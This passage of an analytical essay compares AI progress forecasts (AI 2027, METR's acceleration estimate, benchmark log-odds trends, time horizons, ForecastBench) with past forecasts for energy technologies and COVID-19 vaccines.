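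The authors' forecasts could be accurate even if progress runs below 100% of the scenario's pace, because the scenario described the path they thought most likely, and their median dates were later. Suppose someone's forecast for a milestone follows a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, with a median of 4 years and a spread of 0.7 on the log scale. The single most likely date is about 2.5 years away, with a 76% chance that the milestone comes later. If it arrives exactly at the median, progress will have run at 61% of the pace of the most likely path. A pace of 65% or 75% could therefore be close to what the authors expected, or slightly faster.

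### METR's estimate of November 2026

On one measure, actual progress then overtook the scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the source of the estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies do give it free use of their models.

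The AI Futures Project converted METR's finding into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, its members had published new forecasts from their model. Lifland and colleagues report that even the fastest version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November 2026. The 1.7-fold estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though in February the group had listed AI's help with research among the measures that were behind schedule.

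Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress, which comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit a year and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three to double the total from two to four. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

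Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises her guess to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain.

The estimate is much less certain than the headline suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

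If 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3, and the November surprise mostly disappears. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration. But METR called the 80% figure tentative, and outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

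If METR's central estimate holds up, the boldest published forecasts were too cautious in this case. Showing that another forecaster did better would still require a recorded forecast that gave the result a higher probability. A 20% forecast, for example, would have been at least five times the probability that Kokotajlo's model gave.

The same people had also changed their minds several times, moving their expected dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. As late as August, he gave only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, everyone in the group who made a forecast thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027.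 The group examined why their model had been so far off, but reached no firm conclusion.

### What company leaders said

Todd thinks the heads of AI companies, whom people often dismiss as salespeople, were only slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

The results are worse in AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a site that grades well-known predictions. By September 2026 it had resolved five, and only a prediction of Olympiad gold had come true. Three of the four failed predictions came from company leaders and had deadlines in 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk of xAI that AI would be smarter than any human.

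These two assessments can both be right. Suppose a leader says that an event will happen within six months, a sceptic says it will take ten years, and it happens after twelve months. The leader's date was off by six months and the sceptic's by nine years, but the sceptic was right that it wouldn't happen within six months. The leader's forecast would have been the better guide for someone deciding how soon to prepare, but not for someone who had to pay for a product by the deadline.

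OpenAI's own revenue projection did better than the forecasts of AI Digest's respondents. The survey materials mentioned this projection, which was $11.6 billion for 2025. If OpenAI's revenue rose steadily from an annual rate of $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, which is Epoch AI's figure, the projection implied an annual rate of about $17.7 billion by December 2025. That is more than the respondents' median forecast of $16 billion for all three companies combined, and close to the $20 billion that OpenAI reached. Most respondents must have discounted the projection or not worked out what it implied.

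Companies don't always exaggerate their progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic publicly described the speed-up in its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 on one leading indicator and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR also judged, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that models from July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Bold claims about products can attract investors, whereas a clear statement that AI had doubled the pace of progress would have put Anthropic at a danger threshold in its own safety policy. Its leaders' record on product claims may therefore be a poor guide to their claims about research speed.

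### Choosing whom to score

Hindsight can make bold forecasters look better than they are. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's recent success in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for the forecast. But if a hundred commentators each make a different bold claim with a 5% chance of coming true, about five will be right, and anyone who remembers only those five will overestimate the commentators' foresight.

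Hindsight can also make forecasters who expected fast progress look less accurate. AI Forecast Ledger selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than what the same people usually say. Four failures out of five show that such claims are unreliable, but they don't show how accurate these people would be if they had to give probabilities on questions chosen by someone else.

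The AI Digest survey avoids much of this problem because respondents gave their timelines before anyone knew the results. But the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and Lifland, who co-wrote it, also set the scoring method and decided the results for the AI Digest survey. Lifland kept his own survey entry anonymous, and the group published its calculations, but the group still had to choose which measures to count. A fairer contest would have outside graders and an equally detailed scenario from people who expected slow progress.

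## Were the missed events sudden jumps or fast trends?

A forecast that turned out too low may have missed a sudden jump or only misjudged a steep trend. The difference matters for takeoff because anyone can detect a steep trend in advance by measuring its slope, but there may be no sign of a jump in the earlier data.

The jump-size formula can distinguish a sudden jump from a fast trend if the measure has an earlier trend and a scale on which steady progress makes a straight line. Percentage scores are a poor choice for such a scale.

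### Why adding points goes wrong

Scores on a benchmark usually rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Converting them to log-odds straightens out much of this curve:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of problems that a model solves. A rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71 on this scale, nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, which is 0.81. A rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20, although it also adds two percentage points.

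Todd admits missing this when forecasting for LEAP in August 2025. Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026, but it passed 32% a year early.

The two ways of extending a trend give similar answers at first and then separate quickly. Suppose a score has risen from 5% to 10% in a year:

| Years from now | Adding 5 points a year | Same yearly rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
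| 1 | 15% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 51% |
| 4 | 30% | 69% |

If the score follows the right-hand column, a forecaster who adds points will be only slightly low after one year but will predict less than half the actual score after three. The later result will look like a jump to that forecaster, even though the pace never changed.

But progress may not be steady in log-odds. The method also needs enough past scores to give a reliable slope, and forecasters of MATH and FrontierMath had too few.

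### MATH and FrontierMath

Hypermind's forecasters started from a record of 6.9% on MATH and expected 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% in the following four summers. In log-odds, those are yearly rises of between 0.5 and 0.9, so their path was close to a straight line. That shape was reasonable, so adding percentage points doesn't explain the miss. The slope was far too low, since Minerva raised the record by 2.6 in log-odds at once.

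They had almost no data to estimate the slope from. The 6.9% score dated from March 2021, when the test came out, and the record had hardly moved when Minerva appeared fifteen months later. The jump-size formula requires an earlier rate of progress, so it can't be used here.

The formula can also use the later rate of progress. From Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 to about 97% in 2025, the record rose by roughly 1.15 a year in log-odds. At that pace, Minerva's gain would have taken 2.3 years. It took 1.3, so the jump was about one year. Minerva's result was therefore above the flat trend before it and somewhat above the steeper trend after it, but the jump was still much smaller than the ten-year jumps in the AI Impacts collection.

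FrontierMath had a similar start. The record was 2% when the test appeared in November 2024, and OpenAI's o3, released the following April, scored 18.7% on Epoch AI's tests. The log-odds rose by 2.4 in about five months. People who made their forecasts before OpenAI announced o3 did face a jump.

The next year looks much smoother. The record was 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 51.7% in April 2026, so it rose by 1.5 in log-odds in the twelve months after o3's release. A straight line in log-odds from 18.7% to 51.7% passes through about 41% at the end of December, so the 2025 result that LEAP's experts underestimated lies on a steady trend. The jump at o3's release equaled a little over one year of progress at that pace.

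This line is much easier to draw now than in the summer of 2025. The only trend visible then was a rise from 2% to 18.7% in five months, and a forecaster who extended it would have predicted more than 90% by December.

LEAP's experts made a different mistake in their longer forecasts: they expected a fast trend to slow, which it hasn't done so far. Their medians of 31%, 55% and 75% for the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030 imply that progress would slow to 0.5 a year and then to 0.3.

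Epoch AI corrected errors in the test in spring 2026, so it is unclear whether progress sped up again that year. If the errors limited the highest possible score on the old version to 67%, GPT-5.5's 51.7% would amount to 77% of the solvable problems, and the rise to 94% by September would be well above the previous year's pace. If the limit was 57%, GPT-5.5 had already solved 91% of the solvable problems, and progress slowed.

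### The time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, has a much longer history. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update with more and longer tasks, reports that the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days from 2023 on, and every 89 days from 2024 on.

LEAP's respondents made their forecasts three months after that update. The record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. This implies a doubling time of about 216 days, slower than even the oldest of METR's trends:

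| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days | 10.9 hours |

The table uses doubling times for 50% success, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. Todd's forecast of six hours is close to the middle row.

Anthropic's Mythos then took the record from 1.5 to 3.1 hours, just over one doubling. That gain equals 206 days of progress at the slowest of the three rates and 93 days at the fastest. The formula also subtracts the time since the previous record, but even without that step Mythos was less than seven months ahead of the old trend, so the panel mainly misjudged the slope.

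It is getting harder to say how far the steeper trend has continued. On the day it published the Mythos result, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

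### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI looked for a trend break in its Capabilities Index. From 149 models dating from December 2021 to December 2025, it kept the 17 that set a new record when they came out. It then fitted two straight lines that meet, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend and choosing the one with the smallest squared errors.

The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. A fit with a bend will always have smaller errors than a single line, so Epoch compared the two using two standard measures that penalise extra complexity, and the bend scored better on both. Epoch also resampled the data at random 2,000 times, and the bend scored better in 90% of the samples on one measure and about 80% on the other.

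The size and date of the bend are less certain than its existence. Epoch's 90% ranges are 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

The index also shows how progress can get ahead of an old trend without any large jump. No record-setting model from 2023 on beat the previous record by more than six months of progress at the old rate of 8.3 points a year. GPT-3.5 beat it by eleven months of progress in March 2022, but Epoch advises caution about scores before 2023. Yet by November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro set the last record in the data, the index was about 11 points above where the old trend would have put it, or about 1.3 years of progress at the old rate.

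A few months later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted later results, then added a data point and repeated the process. Progress had sped up on three measures: the index, the time horizon and a combined score for mathematics. The best overall fit to these three used one line for reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and another for all other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep as that of other models.

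OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the latest date in Epoch's range for the bend. Epoch's first method could have dated the bend too early because it required the two lines to meet. When a jump comes just before a steeper trend, that requirement makes the lines meet before the jump. With Epoch's two slopes, a jump of about 3 points in September would put the estimated bend in April. Three points is a little over four months of progress at the old rate, so on this reading the jump was small and most of the later lead came from the steeper slope.

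### Is the break real?

The fourth measure in Epoch's later study, an index based on a machine learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch thinks recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a break in the trend.

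The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct answers. Epoch warns that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Changes in the tests could also have produced some of the bend. Many of the new benchmarks since 2024 test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which suit reasoning models. If the newer tests separate strong models more sharply than the older ones, a steady rise in ability would show up as a steeper line. METR's task set similarly joins very short software tasks to much longer ones, so the two measures might agree because they share a flaw.

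METR's revision shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Changing the task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem when they reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, though both rises are tenfold. The problem affects the size of individual jumps more than the trend. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated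 each system's ability without converting it into human time, their results closely matched METR's curve, and they don't dispute the exponential growth.

Errors in the human times also seem to have little effect on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could still be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

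Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dissented most sharply, arguing in February in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that progress might be about to level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data up to November 2025 and found that growth had begun to slow on 6 June 2025. Such a curve starts to slow at half its final height, and the best models had horizons of about 90 to 110 minutes around that date, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

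METR's results have since gone well past that. Its January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, was 320 minutes, and Mythos reached 3.1 hours at the stricter 80% success rate. Ge and colleagues had said they were only trying to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They also proposed a second model, in which base models and reasoning improve along separate S-curves and multiply each other's effect. The failure of the simple curve doesn't rule out this second model, which put the turning point for reasoning in June 2026.

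In a newer objection, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) accepts the trend on METR's tasks but doubts that it carries over to ordinary work. Naam compares horizons projected from that trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

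Progress on mathematics and programming tests probably sped up in 2024, though how much depends heavily on the tests used. The evidence that AI's usefulness at work broke from its earlier trend is much weaker. METR's November 2026 estimate suggests a further speed-up at one company.

### Why people misjudge breaks

A faster trend is hard to recognise at first. Six months after growth in Epoch's index sped up, the old and new trend lines were only 3.6 points apart, while the uncertainty range for a single model such as Gemini 3 Pro is about 7 points wide. Todd, who recalls that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, often forecast a result halfway between the two. These forecasts were reasonable given the evidence at the time, but they were bound to be too low if the faster trend continued.

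People also make systematic errors when they look for breaks. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), the psychologists Cade Massey and George Wu showed participants red and blue balls drawn one at a time. The draws started from a mostly red bin and could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew the mix in each bin and the chance of a switch in each round, and after every ball they estimated the probability that the switch had happened. The researchers varied the chance of a switch and how different the two bins were.

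Participants focused on the balls and paid too little attention to the conditions that produced them. They reacted too weakly when switches were frequent and the bins were very different, and too strongly when switches were rare and the bins were nearly alike.

If the first ball is blue, one bin is 90% red and the other 90% blue, and there is a 20% chance of a switch each round, the correct probability of a switch is 69%. If the bins are 60% red and 60% blue and the chance is 2%, it is 3%. Someone who says 35% both times has under-reacted in the first case and over-reacted in the second. When the bins are very different but switches are rare, the two errors push the answer in opposite directions.

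AI forecasters have made both errors. After o3's announcement, respondents to AI Digest's survey raised their median FrontierMath forecast by about 40 points because of one result, and ended up too high. By April 2026, LEAP's respondents had two years of evidence for a faster trend in the time horizon, but their median forecasts still matched the slower trend. The experiment is only a loose guide here because its participants knew how often switches happened, while nobody knows how often AI trends break.

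Experience from other subjects can make under-reaction worse. Wars mostly don't start, leaders mostly stay in office and proposed laws mostly fail, so forecasters of world affairs do well by favouring the status quo. Metaculus instructs its own forecasting bots that "the world changes slowly most of the time". On AI benchmarks, favouring the status quo has worked very poorly when it meant expecting the current score to last, and much better when it meant expecting the current rate of improvement to last. Even the latter would have underestimated the index after April 2024.

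### When AI would forecast as well as people

Researchers published a trend forecast in advance for one AI ability, forecasting. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests language models by having them give probabilities on 500 new questions every two weeks. Half of the questions come from prediction sites, and a program writes the other half from data such as share prices and sports records. The benchmark uses Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty so that forecasters who answered different questions can be compared.

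In October 2025 superforecasters had a score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended that trend in *How well can large language models predict the future?* and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. They contrasted this with the statistician Nate Silver's guess of 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one or two years.

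The projection was less certain than its single date suggests. Separate lines for the two kinds of question reached parity in March and June 2026, both earlier than the line for the overall score, even though that score is their average. Several models also relied on the current market forecast, which the organisers showed them for questions from prediction sites, and GPT-4.5 mostly copied it.

LEAP's panelists expected parity later than the trend implied. Their median forecasts were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. These forecasts came out in February 2026, four months after the projection.

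The Forecasting Research Institute's blog post about these results called superforecasters "the most bullish group". Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the post. Many of the superforecasters who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little. The human score comes from a single round in 2024, so models answer different questions from the people they are compared with. Many questions are about weather, sport or finance, where access to data helps more than judgment. New models enter every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the human score by luck. At the time, superforecasters still led the overall table.

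Metaculus's contest avoids some of these problems because people and bots answer the same new questions. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, and a negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Contest | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
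| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |

The spring 2026 result covers 99 questions, and its 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37 includes zero, which would be a tie. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points on questions from May to August. AFP reported that in September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines.

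In the spring, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and the professional team did better on 64% of the questions. The bots came close overall because they often won by larger margins.

Metaculus's scores make the bots' progress look like a jump, but the scores are so noisy that four contests could easily have hidden steady improvement. The bots had, if anything, been falling further behind before they almost caught up within a year. However, each of the earlier scores had a margin of error of about ten points, and Metaculus notes that the true gap could have been 15 points throughout. ForecastBench, which had far more questions, showed steady improvement over the same period.

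The trend published in October 2025 has been a better guide than LEAP's medians so far, at least if near-parity on Metaculus counts. It implied that AI would be close to top forecasters by late 2026, and on Metaculus it was. The comparison is imperfect because Metaculus's best bots search the news and combine several models, while the language models in the ForecastBench projection had no access to news. The two contests also define the human level differently.

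## Do forecasters of other technologies make the same errors?

Energy researchers have also compared expert judgment with forecasts that extend past trends. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts were made in various earlier years and reached at most ten years ahead.

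The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask specialists for probabilities. The rival forecasts came from four models that extend past trends. Some used Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Others used Wright's law, under which it falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time total production doubles:

cost after k doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^k

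With a learning rate of 20%, a $100 device costs $80 after one doubling and $64 after two.

Both methods underestimated progress. In five of the six technologies, the median forecasts for 2019 were higher than the actual cost, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from the climate research centre where one of the study's authors works. The models' medians were closer to the actual cost than the experts' in five of the six cases, and the models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained it much more often. A well-calibrated range of that width misses only one time in ten, so the experts seem to have been overconfident as well as too pessimistic.

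Six technologies is a small sample, though. Even if the medians had been unbiased and the results independent, there would have been an 11% chance of five or more costs coming in below the forecast. The results weren't independent. Meng and colleagues think new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in those years, and the senior author, Laura Diaz Anadon, warned that the technologies were correlated and that the results covered one particular period.

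### Wind power

Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) examined one of these misses in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. In 2015 they had asked wind specialists for a low-cost case, with only a 10% chance that costs would fall further. Between 2014 and 2019 the cost of electricity fell by 28–36% for onshore wind and 28–49% for offshore wind. Both falls were far larger than the median expert had predicted in the low-cost case.

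Extending past cost trends would not have helped. Onshore costs fell at a learning rate of 35–46%, two to four times the long-term rate. Those figures imply that total capacity grew about 1.7-fold over the five years, so a learning rate of 15%, for example, would have predicted a fall of only 11%. Some studies found that offshore wind had become more expensive between 2000 and 2014, so extending that trend would have predicted further increases. The experts correctly expected offshore costs to start falling, but not so fast.

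Cheap loans and cheap steel explain little of the error in the onshore wind forecasts, perhaps 5% of the cost. Wiser and colleagues think the experts may have underestimated how hard developers would work to cut costs once governments began to award contracts by auction. The experts also underestimated how fast turbines would grow, even though they had named turbine size as the most important source of savings. By 2019, 31% of the way through the forecast period, turbines had achieved 44–48% of the growth forecast for 2030.

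The more accurate experts had forecast lower costs in their low and median cases, with a wider gap between the two. For onshore wind, they also tended to know whole systems rather than single components, and several regions. The type of organisation they worked for made no difference.

### When forecasters expect too much

A few years earlier, the usual complaint about energy forecasts was the opposite. BIEE's *Predicting future electricity generating costs* describes a British review of six technologies, including wind, solar and nuclear power, which found that past studies tended to be optimistic. Carbon Brief's *Curbing enthusiasm and anticipating global sideswipes* reports, for example, that analysts expected offshore wind to get cheaper soon, but its costs kept rising for years.

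Costs then fell steeply, which the experts of 2015 did not foresee, before the trend reversed again. Clean Air Task Force (2023) blamed failed auctions and cancelled offshore projects in the UK and the US on people relying too rigidly on particular forecasts. It also reported moderate cost increases for solar and onshore wind. Yet *Clean technology cost projections* finds that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. Someone who looked at only one technology over one decade could easily conclude that forecasters always err in the same direction.

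The XPT, in which people expected too little of AI, also contains two clear cases of expecting too much. One question was about the cost of green hydrogen, which producers make with renewable electricity, and another was about machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the median forecasts for 2024:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
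|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost about twice what the experts had expected. The forecasts for carbon capture were 32 and 60 times too high.

The experts' larger errors fit the idea that experts have high expectations for their own field, which happened to help their forecasts on AI. The evidence for this is thin, because only nine of the tournament's experts specialised in climate and the results on the two questions may share a cause.

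Forecast errors probably also depend on what is being forecast. One laboratory can raise the record on an AI benchmark by releasing one model, but to capture more carbon from the air, companies have to build plants and find someone to pay for them. Similar obstacles have slowed robotaxis. Wind farms also need building and financing, yet their costs fell faster than forecasters expected, perhaps because wind was already a large industry in 2014, when air capture had barely started.

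### SciCast

A broader set of technology forecasts comes from SciCast, a prediction market that George Mason University ran in the 2010s. IARPA funded both SciCast and the contest that the Good Judgment Project won. Questions ranged "from aerospace to zoology", according to George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014). One was whether Amazon would use drones for commercial package delivery by the end of 2017, and the market's forecast in January 2014 was slightly more than 50%. IARPA's *ForeST*, a summary of the funding programme, says researchers used scientific papers and patents to generate questions and asked participants to help write and resolve them.

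SciCast, which Robin Hanson helped develop, was a combinatorial market, where people can forecast how the answer to one question depends on the answer to another. Suppose participants give drone deliveries a 70% chance if regulators permit long flights and a 10% chance if they don't. If permission has a 50% chance, deliveries have a 40% chance. If news leads traders to raise the chance of permission to 80%, the market can raise the chance of deliveries to 58% without anyone trading on that question. This would suit AI questions, where one new model can affect many answers.

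IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* reports that forecasts from a market with more than 10,000 participants and over 700 questions beat accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%. That is the most favourable comparison, and the average might be much lower. The figure also doesn't show whether the market expected inventions too early or too late, since errors of the same size in either direction could produce the same score.

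### Vaccines in 2020

Forecasts of COVID-19 vaccines are a better test of how people handle unusually fast progress. From June to September 2020, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, collected monthly forecasts on a private part of Metaculus. The participants were 10 specialists in vaccines or infectious disease and 11 people from the top 1% of Metaculus forecasters. The researchers averaged everyone's probability distributions with equal weight:

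| Month of forecast | Event | Median date | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Approval in the US or EU | May 2021 | November 2020 – August 2022 |
| July | Approval in the US or EU | April 2021 | October 2020 – July 2022 |
| August | Emergency approval in the US | February 2021 | September 2020 – September 2022 |
| September | Emergency approval in the US | January 2021 | October 2020 – November 2021 |

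Approval came in December 2020. Every median forecast was too late, by about five months at first and one month at the end, but the real date fell inside all four ranges. An approval could come only a few months early but several years late, so a good forecast needed a range that extended much further toward late dates than early ones. The four rows describe nearly the same event, so they are little more than one test.

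The forecasters did worse on vaccine efficacy. In July they thought the first DNA or RNA vaccine would most likely be about 65% effective, and gave a 30% chance that it would be less than 50% effective. It was 95% effective. In June they had given only a 12% chance that any vaccine would show at least 70% efficacy by 10 December, when the Pfizer vaccine did. They also expected that no drug would show a clear survival benefit until March 2021, but dexamethasone did so in July 2020, a date at the 6th percentile of their forecast.

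Experts and trained forecasters were about equally accurate. On the first six questions scored, the experts' combined forecast was more accurate for both approval dates, and the trained forecasters' was more accurate for both efficacy questions. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (2022), the published version of the study, scored 15 questions and found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

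Other specialists were more cautious still. According to Carnegie Mellon University, 28 vaccine experts surveyed in late June 2020 tended to think the general public was unlikely to have an effective vaccine before autumn 2021. US officials were talking about early 2021, which turned out to be closer.

Dattani (2020) suspected that forecasters had relied too much on experts who were trying to manage expectations, and on how long vaccines take in "peacetime". McAndrew and colleagues also suggest that people relied on the history of ordinary vaccines, which was a poor guide because the pandemic had changed the conditions under which vaccines were developed. The history of wind power became a poor guide in much the same way when governments introduced auctions.

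### How often technologies jump

The AI Impacts collection of jumps covers several centuries, unlike the vaccine and wind forecasts, which concern a few recent cases. AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, and 39 of them were equal to a hundred years or more.

Most of them are doubtful. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, written when the collection covered 37 trends, divides the 63 events behind the jumps by how clear the evidence is:

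| Events | Number |
|---|---|
| Clear jump of more than 100 years | 10 |
| Clear jump of 10 to 100 years | 5 |
| Less certain | 48 |

AI Impacts mostly investigated technologies that looked likely to have jumped, so its figure of ten in 37 is not a good estimate of the share of all technologies that make an enormous jump at some point. Suppose 20 of 500 technologies, or 4%, have had a large jump. Researchers looking for dramatic cases might pick 10 of those 20 and only 27 of the other 480. They would find jumps in 27% of their sample, almost seven times the true rate.

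AI Impacts (2015) therefore calls the frequency it found a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. It also expects that many minor errors remain in the data, given how often it has found and corrected others.

Even without this selection, AI Impacts' 1.4% rate of clear hundred-year jumps would be hard to apply to AI, because it is a rate per new data point, not per year. If every new record had that chance, the chance of such a jump within a year would be 16% for a measure with a new record each month and about 0.3% for one with a record every five years.

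The size of a ten-year jump also depends on the technology. At the pace of METR's time horizon since 2023, ten years of progress would be 28 doublings, which would take the record from 3 hours to more than 700 million hours. Old technologies could make ten-year jumps partly because they improved so slowly. An AI jump worth only a year or two of progress might matter more than many of the jumps in the collection, but the historical rate doesn't cover jumps that small.

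A jump can also be predictable. The Eiffel Tower stood far above the trend in tall structures, but anyone who had seen the plans could have forecast its height before construction began. The XPT participant who knew GPT-4's MMLU score months early was in a similar position. AI Impacts compared these events with past trends, not with forecasts, so its figures can't show how many of them people predicted.

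### What a forecaster can use

Experts have underestimated progress in wind power and vaccines as well as in AI, so AI isn't a special case. But they don't underestimate progress in every technology, so a standard correction for pessimism could make some forecasts worse. For example, superforecasters in 2022 predicted a hydrogen cost of $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. If someone had cut their forecast by a third, to $3, because experts had been so wrong about wind, it would have been too low by $4.50 instead of $3.

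Wider ranges are a safer response because they help whichever way the surprise goes. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* gives an idea of how wide they need to be. It extended the trend in solar power costs from 1977 to 2009 and forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The 2030 range spans a factor of more than 25, but results outside either range shouldn't be rare, because the ranges show only the expected size of the error.

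Organisers can also ask experts about things they know better than future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rated how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers used the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings to project costs. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs 83–100% of the time. The actual costs were already known when the researchers made this comparison, so the method has not yet been tested on the harder task of forecasting costs in advance.

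## How can a set of questions tell the speeds apart early?

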